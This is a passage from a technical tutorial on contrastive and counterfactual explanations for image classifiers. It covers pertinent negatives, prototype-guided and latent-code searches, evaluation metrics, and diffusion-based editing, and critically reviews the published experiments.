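| $\gamma$ | Change to the first pixel | Change to the second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.479 | 0.082 |
| 1 | 0.446 | 0.217 |
| 10 | 0.410 | 0.362 |
| 100 | 0.401 | 0.396 |

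As $\gamma$ grows, the change approaches (0.4, 0.4), which looks like a thicker stroke. The second pixel does little to change the classification, but it is included because the autoencoder reconstructs a lone bright pixel badly. This more realistic change has an elastic net value of 0.40, compared with 0.29 for the change found without an autoencoder, so if the search found both, step 6 would return the less realistic one.

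### Choosing the weights

Dhurandhar and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, and $\gamma$ to 100 with an autoencoder and 0 without one. According to *CEM*, Seldon's guide to the open-source implementation, they set $\kappa$ to 0. The guide's examples use the same values, but Seldon recommends testing how robust these values are for each new application.

| Weight | Sign that it is too low | Sign that it is too high |
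|---|---|---|
| $\kappa$ | The new class leads by a hair | The change is larger than it needs to be, or the search finds none |
| $\beta$ | Faint changes spread over many pixels | A few isolated pixels, or no result |
| $\gamma$ | Scattered dots | Strokes much thicker than the class change requires, or additions in unrelated places |

The margin depends on the type of score. For the digits, Dhurandhar and colleagues used logits, where a margin of 5 is possible. Seldon's code takes probabilities, which cannot differ by more than 1, so a margin of 5 could not be reached.

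### Digits with and without the autoencoder

In the 2018 MNIST experiments, the classifier being explained was a small convolutional network with a test accuracy of 99.4%. The explanations were readable without the autoencoder, and adding it made the marked strokes thicker and more complete. The pertinent positive for a 2 grew from a small piece of the tail to a thick tail and much of the curve. The horizontal line that turns a 4 into a 9 and the loop that turns a 1 into a 6 also became more pronounced.

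These thicker pertinent positives contain all the pixels of the thinner ones, and Dhurandhar and colleagues write that the classifier is equally confident in both. The extra pixels are therefore not needed for the prediction, so the thicker positives are not minimal. The autoencoder learned from whole digits and penalises fragments, so the search returns something closer to the smallest part that looks like a digit, which is easier to read.

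The same can happen with a pertinent negative. When the search turned a 0 into an 8, it also added pixels to the bottom loop, which made the two holes closer in size. Dhurandhar and colleagues regard this as an improvement. It does make a better picture of an 8, but the explanation now mixes pixels that change the class with pixels that reduce the autoencoder penalty. A user can separate them by removing one group of added pixels at a time and running the classifier again. If the new class remains, that group wasn't necessary for the change.

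The autoencoder in these experiments compresses 784 pixels to 196 numbers arranged in a 14 by 14 grid. Because this compression is mild, the network can probably redraw many smooth shapes that aren't digits, so it may be better at discouraging isolated dots than at recognising a badly formed 9. This could be tested by comparing its errors on shapes that aren't digits with its errors on real digits.

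Dhurandhar and colleagues judged the realism of the digits by eye instead of measuring it. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, later asked people to make their own counterfactuals for misclassified digits and doodles, and compared them with the output of several methods, including the pertinent negative with an autoencoder penalty. People made larger, meaningful edits instead of minimal ones, bringing the drawing closer to a typical member of the other class. Delaney and colleagues conclude that the computed explanations are not plausible to people. A pertinent negative can still be right about the classifier, which may well respond to a smaller change than a person would draw.

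There seems to be no published test of the original method on a vision transformer.

### Invoices and brain scans

The other two experiments from 2018 didn't use an autoencoder. In one, a network sorted a company's invoices into low, medium and high risk with 91.6% accuracy. Its inputs included events such as "the vendor is on a list of risky vendors" or "the vendor has only a PO box". Dhurandhar and colleagues saw no need for an autoencoder because all combinations of such events are possible. "Absent" also has a clear meaning here, since an event either occurred or didn't.

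Experts looked at the explanations for 45 invoices, 15 from each class. They accepted 90.3% of the pertinent positives and 94.7% of the pertinent negatives. In one case, the network rated an invoice as medium risk because the company had registered the vendor but the goods were a risky kind. The pertinent negative was the vendor's absence from the government's lists of forbidden parties. An expert agreed that the invoice would have been blocked if the vendor had been on those lists.

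The experts accepted 86.6% of the explanations from LIME and 88.2% of those from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the classifier's output back through the layers to score each input. Both methods supplied only positive evidence. Each of the 45 invoices counts for 2.2 percentage points, so the lead over LRP is about one invoice. The figures are presumably averages over several experts, because 90.3% of 45 isn't a whole number, but the paper doesn't explain this. The experts also judged whether the explanations made sense to them, which doesn't show that the explanations were right about the network.

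The brain-scan study explained a network that classified people as autistic or neurotypical from a table of correlations between the activity of 200 brain regions. The data covered only 293 people, too few to train an autoencoder. The network was right in 61% of cases, which is not much better than guessing because the two groups were almost equal in size.

Dhurandhar and colleagues examined ten people, five classified as autistic and five as neurotypical. In four of the five classified as autistic, the pertinent positives lay mostly in the visual network. In all five, the pertinent negatives lay mostly in the default mode network, a group of regions active at rest. In those classified as neurotypical, it was the other way round. Dhurandhar and colleagues point out that this agrees with earlier research on autism. They also suggest that their method is more robust than LRP, because LRP picked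 out the visual network in only two of the five people classified as autistic.

The reversal between the two groups is weaker evidence than it looks. The classifier had a single layer, so each correlation presumably counts towards the same class in every person. If strong connections in the default mode network count as evidence for "neurotypical", they will be pertinent positives for people in that class, and adding them will flip the classification of people in the other class. The method would show this reversal for any such classifier, even if its weights were unrelated to autism.

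### Why every explanation passes the test

Dhurandhar and colleagues also ran their explanations through the classifiers. On all three datasets, the pertinent positives kept the class and the pertinent negatives changed it in 100% of cases. The researchers conclude from this that the method can be trusted.

The selection rule largely guarantees this result, because the solver returns only candidates whose hinge loss is 0. With a margin of 0, the classifier must already rank the required class first or tied for first for these candidates. Checking the returned images repeats a test they had to pass to be selected. SEDC's 100% flip rate in its comparison with importance rankings has the same cause.

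The figure does show that the search found a candidate for every input in the test. The search may find nothing if $c$ is too low, $\beta$ is too high or no addition can turn the image into another class, so the flip rate should count every search the user started. Rounding can also undo a narrow flip, so it is worth saving the changed image as an ordinary image file, reloading it and checking its class again.

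### What counts as absent in a photograph

The method depends on which pixel value is treated as blank, and Dhurandhar and colleagues were working with black backgrounds. In their 2019 paper on structured data, they describe the original method as assuming that all features are positive and that zero is the least interesting value. An implementation can get the blank value wrong even for digits, because the MNIST pixels in the 2018 experiments ran from −0.5 to 0.5, so 0 was mid-grey, not black.

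A colour photograph has no pixel value that clearly means nothing is there. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggested using the most common pixel value in the image, such as the median, and treating any move away from it as an addition. Seldon's code can use the median or mean of each pixel over the training images, which its guide calls naive. The code then compares distances from this blank value. If the blank value is 0.5, changing a light pixel of 0.6 to a dark 0.3 counts as an addition because 0.3 is further from 0.5, even though the light area has disappeared.

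Luss, Chen and colleagues, most of whom had worked on the original method, accept this objection in *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions* (2019). They note that an object can be darker than its background. If black counts as blank, brightening the pixels of a crow against a pale sky is an addition, even though it erases the crow. Removal methods have the same problem when they fill in a region, because no single colour is neutral for the classifier.

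Their solution is to add concepts instead of brightness. They use functions $g_1, g_2, \dots$ that each measure one attribute, such as make-up or a fringe, and increase with the amount of it. An addition is a change that lowers none of these values. The search also no longer edits pixels. It changes the latent code $z$ of a generative model $G$, so every candidate is an image the model can produce:

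$$\min_{z}\ \gamma\sum_i \max\{g_i(x)-g_i(G(z)),\,0\} + \beta\,\|g(G(z))\|_1 + c\, f^{\text{neg}}_\kappa + \eta\,\|x-G(z)\|_2^2 + \nu\,\|z_x-z\|_2^2$$

The $\gamma$ term in this formula penalises any loss of an attribute, rather than an autoencoder's error. The $\beta$ term keeps the number of attributes low, and the hinge loss is the same as before. The last two terms keep the new image close to the query image and its code close to the query image's code $z_x$.

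Luss and colleagues tested this on photographs of celebrities, with a ResNet-50 that classified faces by age, sex and whether they were smiling. They trained a separate small network to detect each of 11 attributes. In one example, the classifier labelled a face as a smiling young man. After the search added brown hair, make-up and a fringe, the label changed to a smiling old woman. In another example, the classifier labelled a face as not smiling because it lacked high cheekbones.

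Such explanations are unreliable when the attribute detectors are inaccurate. The detector for "oval face" was right for only 63.7% of test images, yet several of the published explanations include the absence of an oval face. A user should leave out attributes that the detectors can't recognise reliably.

The rule against removing anything is only a penalty, so the search can break it. One published pertinent negative turns a woman into a man partly by removing her fringe, which Luss and colleagues acknowledge violates the rule. The published weights may partly explain this. With $\gamma$ and $\beta$ both at 100, lowering an attribute from 1 to 0.9 raises the $\gamma$ term by 10 and lowers the $\beta$ term by 10, so the two cancel. Luss and colleagues report also having to try $\beta = 0$ for the faces, which would restore the protection against removal.

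For photographs of skin lesions, which have no labelled attributes, they used a variational autoencoder whose latent code separates properties such as size, roundness and darkness. In one explanation, a melanoma would have been a nevus, a harmless mole, if it had been rounder, which fits medical knowledge that melanomas tend to be asymmetrical. But someone has to decide which direction of each property counts as adding, and the published explanations include both "lighter" and "darker", and both "rounder" and "more oval". If making a lesion darker adds something, making it lighter should remove something, so the difference between present and absent mostly disappears for lesions.

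The extension also solves the problem only for pertinent negatives. To find pertinent positives, Luss and colleagues divide the photograph into 200 segments and mask all but a few. The result still depends on the value used to fill the masked segments, as in SEDC. On the faces, the method had to keep 16 segments on average to preserve the class.

In a study with 200 online workers with jobs in information technology, the combined explanations were rated slightly more useful than LIME and Grad-CAM. The advantage came mainly from the pertinent negatives, while the pertinent positives did about as well as Grad-CAM. But the pertinent negatives were written descriptions of which attributes had changed, and the other explanations were pictures that people had to interpret, so some of the advantage may come from the use of words. The workers also rated their own understanding of the classifier,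 but nobody tested whether they could predict its answers.

IBM's AIX360 toolkit includes the code for faces. Its tutorial, *CEM MAF CelebA.ipynb*, describes a pertinent positive as a set of features in which removing any one would change the class. But a set of features can be sufficient for a class without each feature being necessary, as with the two dogs.

### Is a pertinent negative anything more than a counterfactual?

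Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations*, argue that computing a pertinent negative is the same task as computing a counterfactual. They define a pertinent negative as the smallest change that gives another class:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x+\delta) = y' \neq h(x)$$

Here $h$ returns the predicted class and $y'$ is the new class. If $x' = x + \delta$ is the changed image, the problem is equivalent to finding the image $x'$ closest to $x$ that the classifier assigns to $y'$, which is the usual definition of a counterfactual.

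The algebra is correct, but the definition leaves out the rule that a pertinent negative may only add to the image. With that rule, a pertinent negative is still a counterfactual, though not always the nearest one. For example, removing a stroke turns the 6 into a 5, and no addition can produce that simple counterfactual. A pertinent negative for the same image would have to turn the 6 into something else, such as an 8, and might need a much larger change. The definition from logic that Kelly and Chockler cite doesn't require additions. It defines a contrastive explanation as a set of features that can change the prediction when they take other values, with no unnecessary features in the set. In the two-pixel example, that set is the first pixel alone, while the elastic net with $\beta = 0.1$ changes both pixels.

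The rule is worth having for digits and invoices, where it gives the explanation a clear form, such as "this is a 3 because there is no line here". It is less useful for photographs, because the blank value is arbitrary and the attribute version sometimes removes things anyway. For photographs, it is more accurate to call the result a counterfactual and list what the search added and removed.

The pertinent positive doesn't reduce to a counterfactual in this way, but it can be uninformative. A classifier assigns some class even to a blank image, and the smallest pertinent positive for every query image of that class is empty. Artelt and Hammer suggest giving only the pertinent negative in such cases, or forcing the search to keep certain features. In their tests on handwritten digits with a simple linear classifier, the sparsest pertinent positives they found often had only a few pixels and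 sometimes none. It is therefore useful to classify a blank image before running the method, to see which class is affected.

The penalty on size also dims the pixels that the search keeps, so a white stroke may come back as dark grey. To deal with this, Artelt and Hammer first find which features can be switched off, then move the remaining ones as close to their original values as the class allows. On a small table of flower measurements, this reduced the average distance to the original values from 0.62 to 0.01, but on breast cancer data the distance stayed at 0.89. Their guarantees hold only for simple models, but a user can easily try the idea with a neural network by restoring the kept pixels to their original brightness and running the classifier again. If the class is still the same, the restored version is better to show, because every pixel in it comes unchanged from the query image.

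## Guiding the search with class prototypes and latent codes

An autoencoder penalty favours any realistic image, including one that still looks like the old class. *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (Van Looveren and Klaise, 2019) gives the example of a handwritten 5 that a search with this penalty altered until the classifier labelled it a 3. The result still looks like a 5, and the autoencoder reconstructs it as a clear 5. The penalty did little to prevent this because the autoencoder was trained on all ten digits, and a slightly altered 5 is still close to the 5s in its training data.

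Van Looveren and Klaise therefore require a counterfactual to resemble the training images of its new class, not just training images in general. In their house-price example, a model values a house at less than £500,000, and adding bedrooms alone might push the valuation above that figure. The resulting house is not unusual, but its floor area is still typical of cheaper houses, so it is a poor example of the higher price range.

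### Adding a pull towards the new class

Their method reuses the encoder half of the autoencoder:

1. Take a sample of training images and let the classifier label them.
2. Encode these images and the query image.
3. For each class, average the $K$ latent codes closest to the query's code. This average is the class prototype.
4. Choose the closest prototype that belongs to another class.
5. Run the solver of the contrastive explanations method with an extra term that pulls the image's code towards this prototype.

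With $\text{ENC}$ for the encoder and $x_k^i$ for the $k$-th closest image of class $i$, the prototype and the extra term are:

$$\text{proto}_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{ENC}(x_k^i), \qquad L_{\text{proto}} = \theta\,\|\text{ENC}(x+\delta)-\text{proto}_j\|_2^2$$

Here $j$ is the class chosen in step 4, and $\theta$ sets the strength of the pull. The hinge loss and the elastic net stay in the objective, and the reconstruction penalty becomes optional. Unlike a pertinent negative, the change may remove strokes as well as add them.

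$K$ can affect which class the search moves toward. Suppose the query's code is (0, 0), class A has codes (2, 0) and (6, 0), and class B has codes (0, 3) and (0, 3.4). With $K=1$, the prototypes of A and B are 2 and 3 away, so the search moves toward A. With $K=2$, the distances are 4 and 3.2, so it moves toward B. On digits, increasing $K$ at first made the results more realistic, because the prototype moved away from the border between the two classes, but averaging over all the images of a class made them worse again. Van Looveren and Klaise used $K=5$ for their main experiment, with $\theta=200$, or 100 when they kept the reconstruction penalty.

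A user who wants a particular alternative class can use that class's prototype instead of the closest one. The final class is worth checking in either case, because any class other than the original can satisfy the hinge loss.

### Results on 1,500 digits

To measure how well a counterfactual $x'$ fits its new class, Van Looveren and Klaise trained a separate autoencoder for each digit and defined two scores, for both of which lower is better:

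$$\text{IM1} = \frac{\|x'-\text{AE}_{\text{new}}(x')\|_2^2}{\|x'-\text{AE}_{\text{old}}(x')\|_2^2+\epsilon}, \qquad \text{IM2} = \frac{\|\text{AE}_{\text{new}}(x')-\text{AE}(x')\|_2^2}{\|x'\|_1+\epsilon}$$

IM1 divides the reconstruction error of the new class's autoencoder by that of the old class's. A value above 1 means the old class's autoencoder reconstructs the image better. IM2 compares the reconstruction by the new class's autoencoder with that of an autoencoder trained on all digits. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The "3" that looked like a 5 had an IM1 of 1.81, while a more convincing 6 made with a prototype had 1.04.

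A 2019 experiment on MNIST tested six objectives using 50 images of each digit and three random seeds per image, for a total of 1,500 counterfactuals per objective. The classifier was a small convolutional network with 98.6% accuracy, and the searches ran on a laptop.

| Terms in the objective | Seconds | Gradient steps | IM1 | IM2 (×10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss, elastic net | 13.06 | 5,158 | 1.56 | 1.65 |
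| Hinge loss, elastic net, autoencoder | 8.40 | 2,380 | 1.36 | 1.60 |
| Hinge loss, elastic net, prototype | 3.06 | 835 | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| Hinge loss, elastic net, autoencoder, prototype | 2.31 | 497 | 1.21 | 1.26 |
| Elastic net, prototype | 1.93 | 777 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Elastic net, autoencoder, prototype | 4.01 | 1,116 | 1.19 | 1.27 |

The prototype made the search about four times faster. Without it, the search spent most of its time finding a workable weight $c$ for the hinge loss. The prototype also improved both scores much more than the autoencoder did, and adding the autoencoder to the prototype made the scores slightly worse.

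The simplest objective made the smallest changes, as expected, since it only has to flip the class and keep the change small. Adding the prototype made the changes larger, but by less than adding the autoencoder did.

All six IM1 averages are above 1, so even with the best objective, the old class's autoencoder reconstructed the images better on average than the new class's did. A few very high ratios can raise an average, but these still suggest that many of the counterfactuals hadn't fully become members of the new class.

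The prototype also affected which digits the search produced. In a larger run with the hinge loss and the autoencoder but no prototype, 2,819 of 5,377 counterfactuals (52%) were 8s and only eight were 1s. When the prototype replaced the autoencoder, 12% were 8s. If most images get the same alternative class, the search objective may therefore be the cause, and it is worth checking before drawing conclusions about the classifier.

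### What the two scores miss

*On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) found that bad counterfactuals can score well on both IM1 and IM2. In one example, an almost completely black image had a better IM2 than a readable 8, presumably because the two autoencoders reconstruct a black image in much the same way. Tiny changes to an image can also produce a good IM1, because they hardly affect the reconstruction errors.

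IM2 also depends on how the pixels are scaled. With values from −0.5 to 0.5, the prototype method scored 0.53 (multiplied by 100) and a generative method scored 0.17. When Hvilshøj and colleagues rescaled the same images to values from 0 to 1 and retrained the autoencoders, the scores rose to 1.94 and 1.47. The generative method's score is lower, and so better, on both scales, but someone who compared its 1.47 from one paper with the prototype method's 0.53 from another would conclude that the prototype method is better. The scores change partly because a black pixel counts as 0.5 in IM2's denominator on the first scale and as 0 on the second.

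On photographs of faces, the scores hardly distinguished the methods at all:

| Method | IM1 | IM2 (×100) | Oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search, after Wachter and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.47 | 82.8% |
| Prototype method | 0.99 | 0.52 | 32.8% |
| Generative model | 1.03 | 0.53 | 89.9% |

The generative method has the worst IM1 and IM2 scores, although its faces looked the most realistic. As a remedy, Hvilshøj and colleagues propose the oracle score, which is the share of counterfactuals that a separately trained classifier (the oracle) assigns to the same class as the classifier being explained. Tiny adversarial changes tend to fool only one network, so they should score badly.

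The prototype method's 32.8% is poor, and it scored only 37.7% on digits. Hvilshøj and colleagues ran it with the default settings of Seldon's software, so better-chosen weights might have improved its scores. The generative method also explained a different classifier from the other two, so the table isn't a fair ranking of the methods.

One weakness of the oracle score is that it depends on which oracle is used. When Hvilshøj and colleagues changed the pixel scale and trained a new oracle, the score for the same digits from the gradient search fell from 73.4% to 48.3%. Using several oracles is therefore safer. A low score also doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong, since the classifier being explained may respond to something that other classifiers ignore.

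*DA-DGCEx* (2021) reports a similar problem, with IM1 much lower for some unrealistic counterfactuals from the prototype method than for more realistic ones from a competing method. If a user does report IM1, it helps to give the two reconstruction errors separately and state the pixel scale and autoencoders used.

### The cost of estimating gradients from queries

The searches in the first table used the classifier's gradients. With query-only access, a user has to estimate them, for instance by raising and lowering each input value slightly:

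$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k} \approx \frac{f(x+\epsilon_k)-f(x-\epsilon_k)}{2\epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon_k$ changes only input value $k$, by the amount $\epsilon$. Estimating a gradient this way takes two calls per input value, or 1,568 calls for a 28 by 28 digit and 301,056 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph. The simplest objective needed 5,158 steps on average, so explaining a single digit with it would take about 8 million calls.

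The prototype can avoid this problem. It already pulls the image towards another class, so Van Looveren and Klaise could drop the hinge loss, the only term whose gradient involves the classifier. The search then calls the classifier once per step, only to check whether the class has changed. In a separate timing test, 100 steps took 0.53 seconds without the hinge loss, compared with 54.64 seconds for the simplest objective with estimated gradients. The user still needs an encoder and a sample of images that the classifier has labelled.

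The objective with only the elastic net and the prototype has the best IM1 in the table, but without the hinge loss, the classifier no longer influences the direction of the search. It only labels the sample images and determines which candidates count as counterfactuals. Two classifiers that label the sample in the same way would produce the same search path, even if one relied on the whole digit and the other on a single stroke. The result may therefore include changes that don't affect the classifier's output. The user can find these by undoing parts of the change, as with the thickened strokes of a pertinent negative.

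Dhurandhar and colleagues keep the hinge loss in their query-only version for tabular data, the model agnostic contrastive explanations method (MACEM). Instead of testing each input separately, MACEM estimates the gradient from $q$ random directions $u_j$:

$$\hat{\nabla} f(x) = \frac{d}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q}\frac{f(x+\mu u_j)-f(x)}{\mu}\,u_j$$

Here $d$ is the number of inputs and $\mu$ is a small step. The formula printed in the 2019 paper divides by $\mu$ twice, which would make the estimate far too large. Each gradient takes $q+1$ queries, regardless of the number of inputs.

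Fewer queries make the estimate noisier. If the function is linear near $x$, the expected squared error is $(d-1)/q$ times the squared length of the true gradient. With 100 directions, the typical error is about 0.4 times the gradient's length for a table with 20 columns, 2.8 times for a 28-by-28-pixel digit and 39 times for a colour photograph. Some of this noise averages out over many steps, but the method suits tables much better than photographs.

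### Changing only the latent code

A stricter use of an autoencoder is to search among latent codes instead of images, as Luss and colleagues did with a generative model of faces. The basic procedure is:

1. Encode the query image.
2. Decode the current code and run the classifier on the result.
3. Pass the gradient back through the classifier and the decoder, and adjust the code.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the classifier gives the target class a high enough probability.

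*Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2019) introduced REVISE, an early version of latent-code search that uses a generative model, such as a variational autoencoder, trained on the same data as the classifier. *Latent-CF* (Bruss, 2020) proposed plain gradient descent on the latent code as a baseline for other methods.

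Searching over latent codes doesn't guarantee a realistic image, because the decoder also turns unusual codes into images, which may look unlike anything in the training data. In *Clarity*, Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022) found that REVISE's images were generally better and less noisy than those from searches over pixels, but still sometimes unrealistic.

Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows*, address this with a method called PLACE. It adds a normalising flow, an invertible network that can compute how probable a code is. Given the target class $\tilde y$, PLACE looks for the code $z'$ that minimises

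$$\lambda_1\max(0.5+\epsilon-p(\tilde y \mid G(z')),\,0) + \lambda_2\|z-z'\|_2 - \lambda_3\log p_F(z' \mid \tilde y) + \lambda_4\,\text{LPIPS}(x,G(z'))$$

Here $z$ is the query's code, $G$ is the decoder and $p_F$ is the density from the flow. The first term stops affecting the search once the target class has a probability slightly above one half. The next term keeps the code close to the original, and the density term favours codes typical of the target class. LPIPS measures how different two images look by comparing their features in a neural network. PLACE needs the classifier's gradients.

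Lenkiewicz and colleagues compared PLACE with REVISE and Clarity on photographs of faces, using a ResNet-34 that detects smiles. All three methods changed the class every time.

| Method | LPIPS (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) | Log density (higher is better) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.244 | 105.0 | −2,210 | 10,424 |
| REVISE | 0.952 | 442.7 | −1,909 | 4,269 |
| PLACE | 0.210 | 124.3 | −1,951 | 7,526 |

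According to the paper's abstract, PLACE substantially improves the log density, but REVISE did better on the faces. Yet REVISE's images were by far the worst on LPIPS and FID. A code can therefore have a high density under this flow and still decode to a poor image, so the images still need to be inspected.

On digits, PLACE had the best log density (−120.7, compared with −134.1 for Clarity and −135.7 for REVISE), but this is less impressive because PLACE maximises the same quantity during its search. It also moved further from the original, with a distance of 16.0 compared with about 13.8. Lenkiewicz and colleagues leave a comparison with diffusion-based methods to future work.

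### Learning the change in advance

All these methods run a new search for every image. Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, instead train a small network once. This network, the shift predictor, takes a latent code and a list of desired attributes, such as "bald" or "heavy makeup", and returns a new code. StyleGAN2, a generative network that produces realistic faces, turns the new code into an image. The training loss penalises wrong attributes and large changes to the code.

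Alipour and colleagues used this to explain a classifier that labelled faces as attractive or unattractive. For each attribute, they estimated how often changing it would flip the label. Among faces labelled unattractive, adding heavy makeup or making the face younger flipped the label most often.

They describe the classifier as a black box, but their training procedure implies gradients through the classifier that predicts the attributes. In the experiments, this attribute classifier seems to have been separate from the attractiveness classifier, which they only needed to query. They also acknowledge that the method doesn't separate the effects of different attributes well. If adding makeup also makes a face look younger, we can't credit the flip to makeup alone.

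### Finding a direction with queries

Latent codes also make it easier to find counterfactuals using only queries to the classifier. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (Sobieski and Biecek, 2024) uses a diffusion autoencoder, whose decoder is a diffusion model. The autoencoder represents an image by a semantic code, typically of 512 numbers, and a noise code as large as the image. The semantic code contains most of the content, and the noise code contains small details such as single strands of hair.

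Their method needs only one source image to find directions in which to move the semantic code:

1. Encode the source image and keep its noise code fixed.
2. Make many small random changes to the semantic code and decode each result.
3. Query the classifier on these images and measure how much each differs from the source image, using LPIPS.
4. Train a small proxy network to predict both numbers from the semantic code.
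5. Compute the proxy's gradient, which shows how to lower the old class's score without changing the image much. The proxy's second derivatives supply further directions.
6. To explain any other image, move its semantic code by several different amounts along one of these directions, decode the results and choose the amount that best balances the class change against the size of the edit.

Because the proxy is differentiable, the method needs the classifier's scores but not its gradients. Class labels alone would give the proxy much less to learn from. Sobieski and Biecek report that directions found on one image can flip the classifier's decisions across a whole dataset. Each further image then needs only the queries for step 6, though every query also requires a full run of the diffusion decoder.

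### Editing the codes of a foundation model

DiDAE, the method in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026), uses a foundation model, a large network trained for general use, as its encoder. It keeps the encoder fixed and trains only a diffusion decoder to reconstruct images from the encoder's codes. For faces, the encoder is CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions.

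To explain a separate classifier, DiDAE first fits a linear probe, a simple model that predicts the classifier's output from the code $z$ as $w^\top z$. It then moves the code along a chosen direction $v$, such as hair colour, until the probe's score has the opposite sign:

$$z' = z - \frac{2\,w^\top z}{w^\top v}\,v$$

Suppose $w=(2,1)$ and $z=(1,1)$, so the probe's score is 3. Along the first coordinate, the formula gives $(-2,1)$, and along the second it gives $(1,-5)$. Both score −3, but the second edit is twice as long because the probe's weight on that coordinate is half as large. If the probe hardly depends on a direction, the edit becomes very large and the decoder may produce nonsense.

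DiDAE needs no search, so it is very fast. Bender and Morik measured how many counterfactuals changed both the classifier's prediction and that of a second classifier trained to imitate it. Requiring both to change rules out many adversarial changes. These are the results for a ResNet-18 that detects blond hair, on an Nvidia A100 graphics card. The other four methods use diffusion models to edit the image.

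| Method | Flip rate confirmed by a second classifier | Counterfactuals per second |
|---|---|---|
| DiME | 20.0% | 0.01 |
| ACE | 26.5% | 0.01 |
| FastDiME | 12.0% | 1.25 |
| SCE | 92.0% | 0.02 |
| DiDAE | 42.0% | 12.04 |

SCE outperforms DiDAE by 50 percentage points, a large difference that Bender and Morik describe as "slightly outperforms". SCE is the better choice for a user who wants to explain a single photograph, even though it takes about 50 seconds. DiDAE is better for producing thousands of images, since it yields about five usable counterfactuals per second even after the failures are discarded. Bender and Morik mainly use it to retrain classifiers that rely on the wrong feature.

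When the classifier was itself a linear probe on CLIP, DiDAE's confirmed flip rate was 49.0%, while DiME, ACE and FastDiME reached no more than 11.5%. SCE can't explain such probes. DiDAE has an advantage here because its formula works on the classifier itself. For the ResNet, the formula only guarantees that the imitation's prediction changes, so the user has to run each decoded image through the real classifier.

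### What the decoder changes by itself

In all methods that search latent codes, the decoder rarely reproduces an image exactly, even when the code hasn't changed. It may smooth the skin, blur the background or lose a small mark, and the classifier may respond to these changes. Alipour and colleagues note that autoencoders tend to lose detail on complex images, which is one reason they used StyleGAN2. But they explained 200 faces that StyleGAN2 had generated, so they never had to find a code for a real photograph. Bender and Morik name the same kind of loss as a likely reason for DiDAE's lower flip rate.

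Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.95 for "smiling" and its counterfactual a probability of 0.40. If the photograph decoded without any edit has a probability of 0.70, the decoder accounts for 2.10 of the total drop of 3.35 in log-odds, and the edit accounts for the other 1.25. A user who compares only the photograph and the counterfactual would attribute the whole drop to the altered mouth.

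The check is to decode the unedited code and run the classifier on the result:

- If the class has already changed, the decoder isn't suitable for explaining that image, and the user should count the image as a failure.
- If the class is the same but the log-odds have moved a lot, the user should report the decoder's share of the change separately.
- If the log-odds have hardly moved, the counterfactual can be compared with the decoded version. Showing the two side by side keeps the reader from mistaking the decoder's smoothing for part of the explanation.

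Distance measures also need unedited reconstructions as a baseline. PLACE's LPIPS of 0.21 is measured between the original photograph and the counterfactual, so it includes any changes the autoencoder made by itself. Lenkiewicz and colleagues give no figure for unedited reconstructions, so readers cannot tell how large the edits were.

The check can't reveal every gap in what the decoder has learned. Suppose a classifier of chest X-rays relies on a small metal marker that one hospital places in the corner, and the decoder never learned to draw it. If an X-ray contains the marker, decoding removes it, and the check would catch any resulting change of class. An X-ray without the marker passes the check because decoding changes nothing important, but the search can't add the marker, so it will either fail or find a weaker reason for the class to change. A user who suspects such a feature can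 encode and decode several images that contain it and see whether it survives. Region swapping and segment removal also help, because they work with the content of real images and don't depend on what a decoder can draw.

Several remedies can reduce the loss. The simplest is to transfer only the difference between the two decoded images to the original photograph:

$$x' = x + G(z') - G(z)$$

If the code hasn't changed, this reproduces the original exactly. It works best for changes of colour or texture. If a shape has moved, a faint copy of the old outline may remain. The sum can also contain pixel values outside the permitted range, so the user has to clip them and run the classifier again on the final image.

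A more direct way to deal with missing features is to train the decoder on images like those the classifier will see, including any with unusual markers. The user can also penalize differences between the classifier's outputs for an image and its reconstruction during training, although Chowdhury and colleagues found that a generator can satisfy a similar penalty by adding invisible noise. A diffusion autoencoder's noise code preserves more detail than a short code alone, but recovering it from a photograph is also inexact, so the unedited reconstruction still needs checking.

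## Restricting a diffusion model's edit to a small region

A search among latent codes can alter any part of an image, because the decoder redraws all of it. Early methods that edited photographs with a diffusion model had the same problem. Several newer ones allow changes only in a small region, so the user at least knows where to look.

### How a classifier steers a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. In training, a program mixes each image $x$ with random noise $\varepsilon$, in proportions that depend on a step number $t$:

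$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

At a step where $\bar\alpha_t = 0.64$, the mixture is 0.8 times the image plus 0.6 times the noise. A network learns to predict the noise from the mixture. To generate an image, the model starts with pure noise, predicts the noise, removes a little of it, and repeats until none is left. It sets the layout in the early steps and fills in details later. To edit a photograph, the user adds noise only up to an intermediate step and denoises from there, which preserves the rough layout.

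A classifier can steer this process. At each step, its gradient pulls the image towards the alternative class $y'$, in addition to the model's own pull towards realistic images:

$$\nabla_{z_t}\log p(z_t) + s\,\nabla_{z_t}\log p(y' \mid z_t)$$

The guidance scale $s$ sets how strongly the classifier influences the edit. Ordinary classifiers are trained on clean images, so their gradients on noisy ones are of little use. According to *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), DiME (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) was the first counterfactual method to use a diffusion model. Before each guided step, DiME runs the remaining denoising steps to get a clean image and computes the gradient on that image. An edit that starts at step 60 therefore takes about 1,800 denoising steps.

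FastDiME, a later version, estimates the clean image in one step by subtracting the predicted noise $\hat\varepsilon$:

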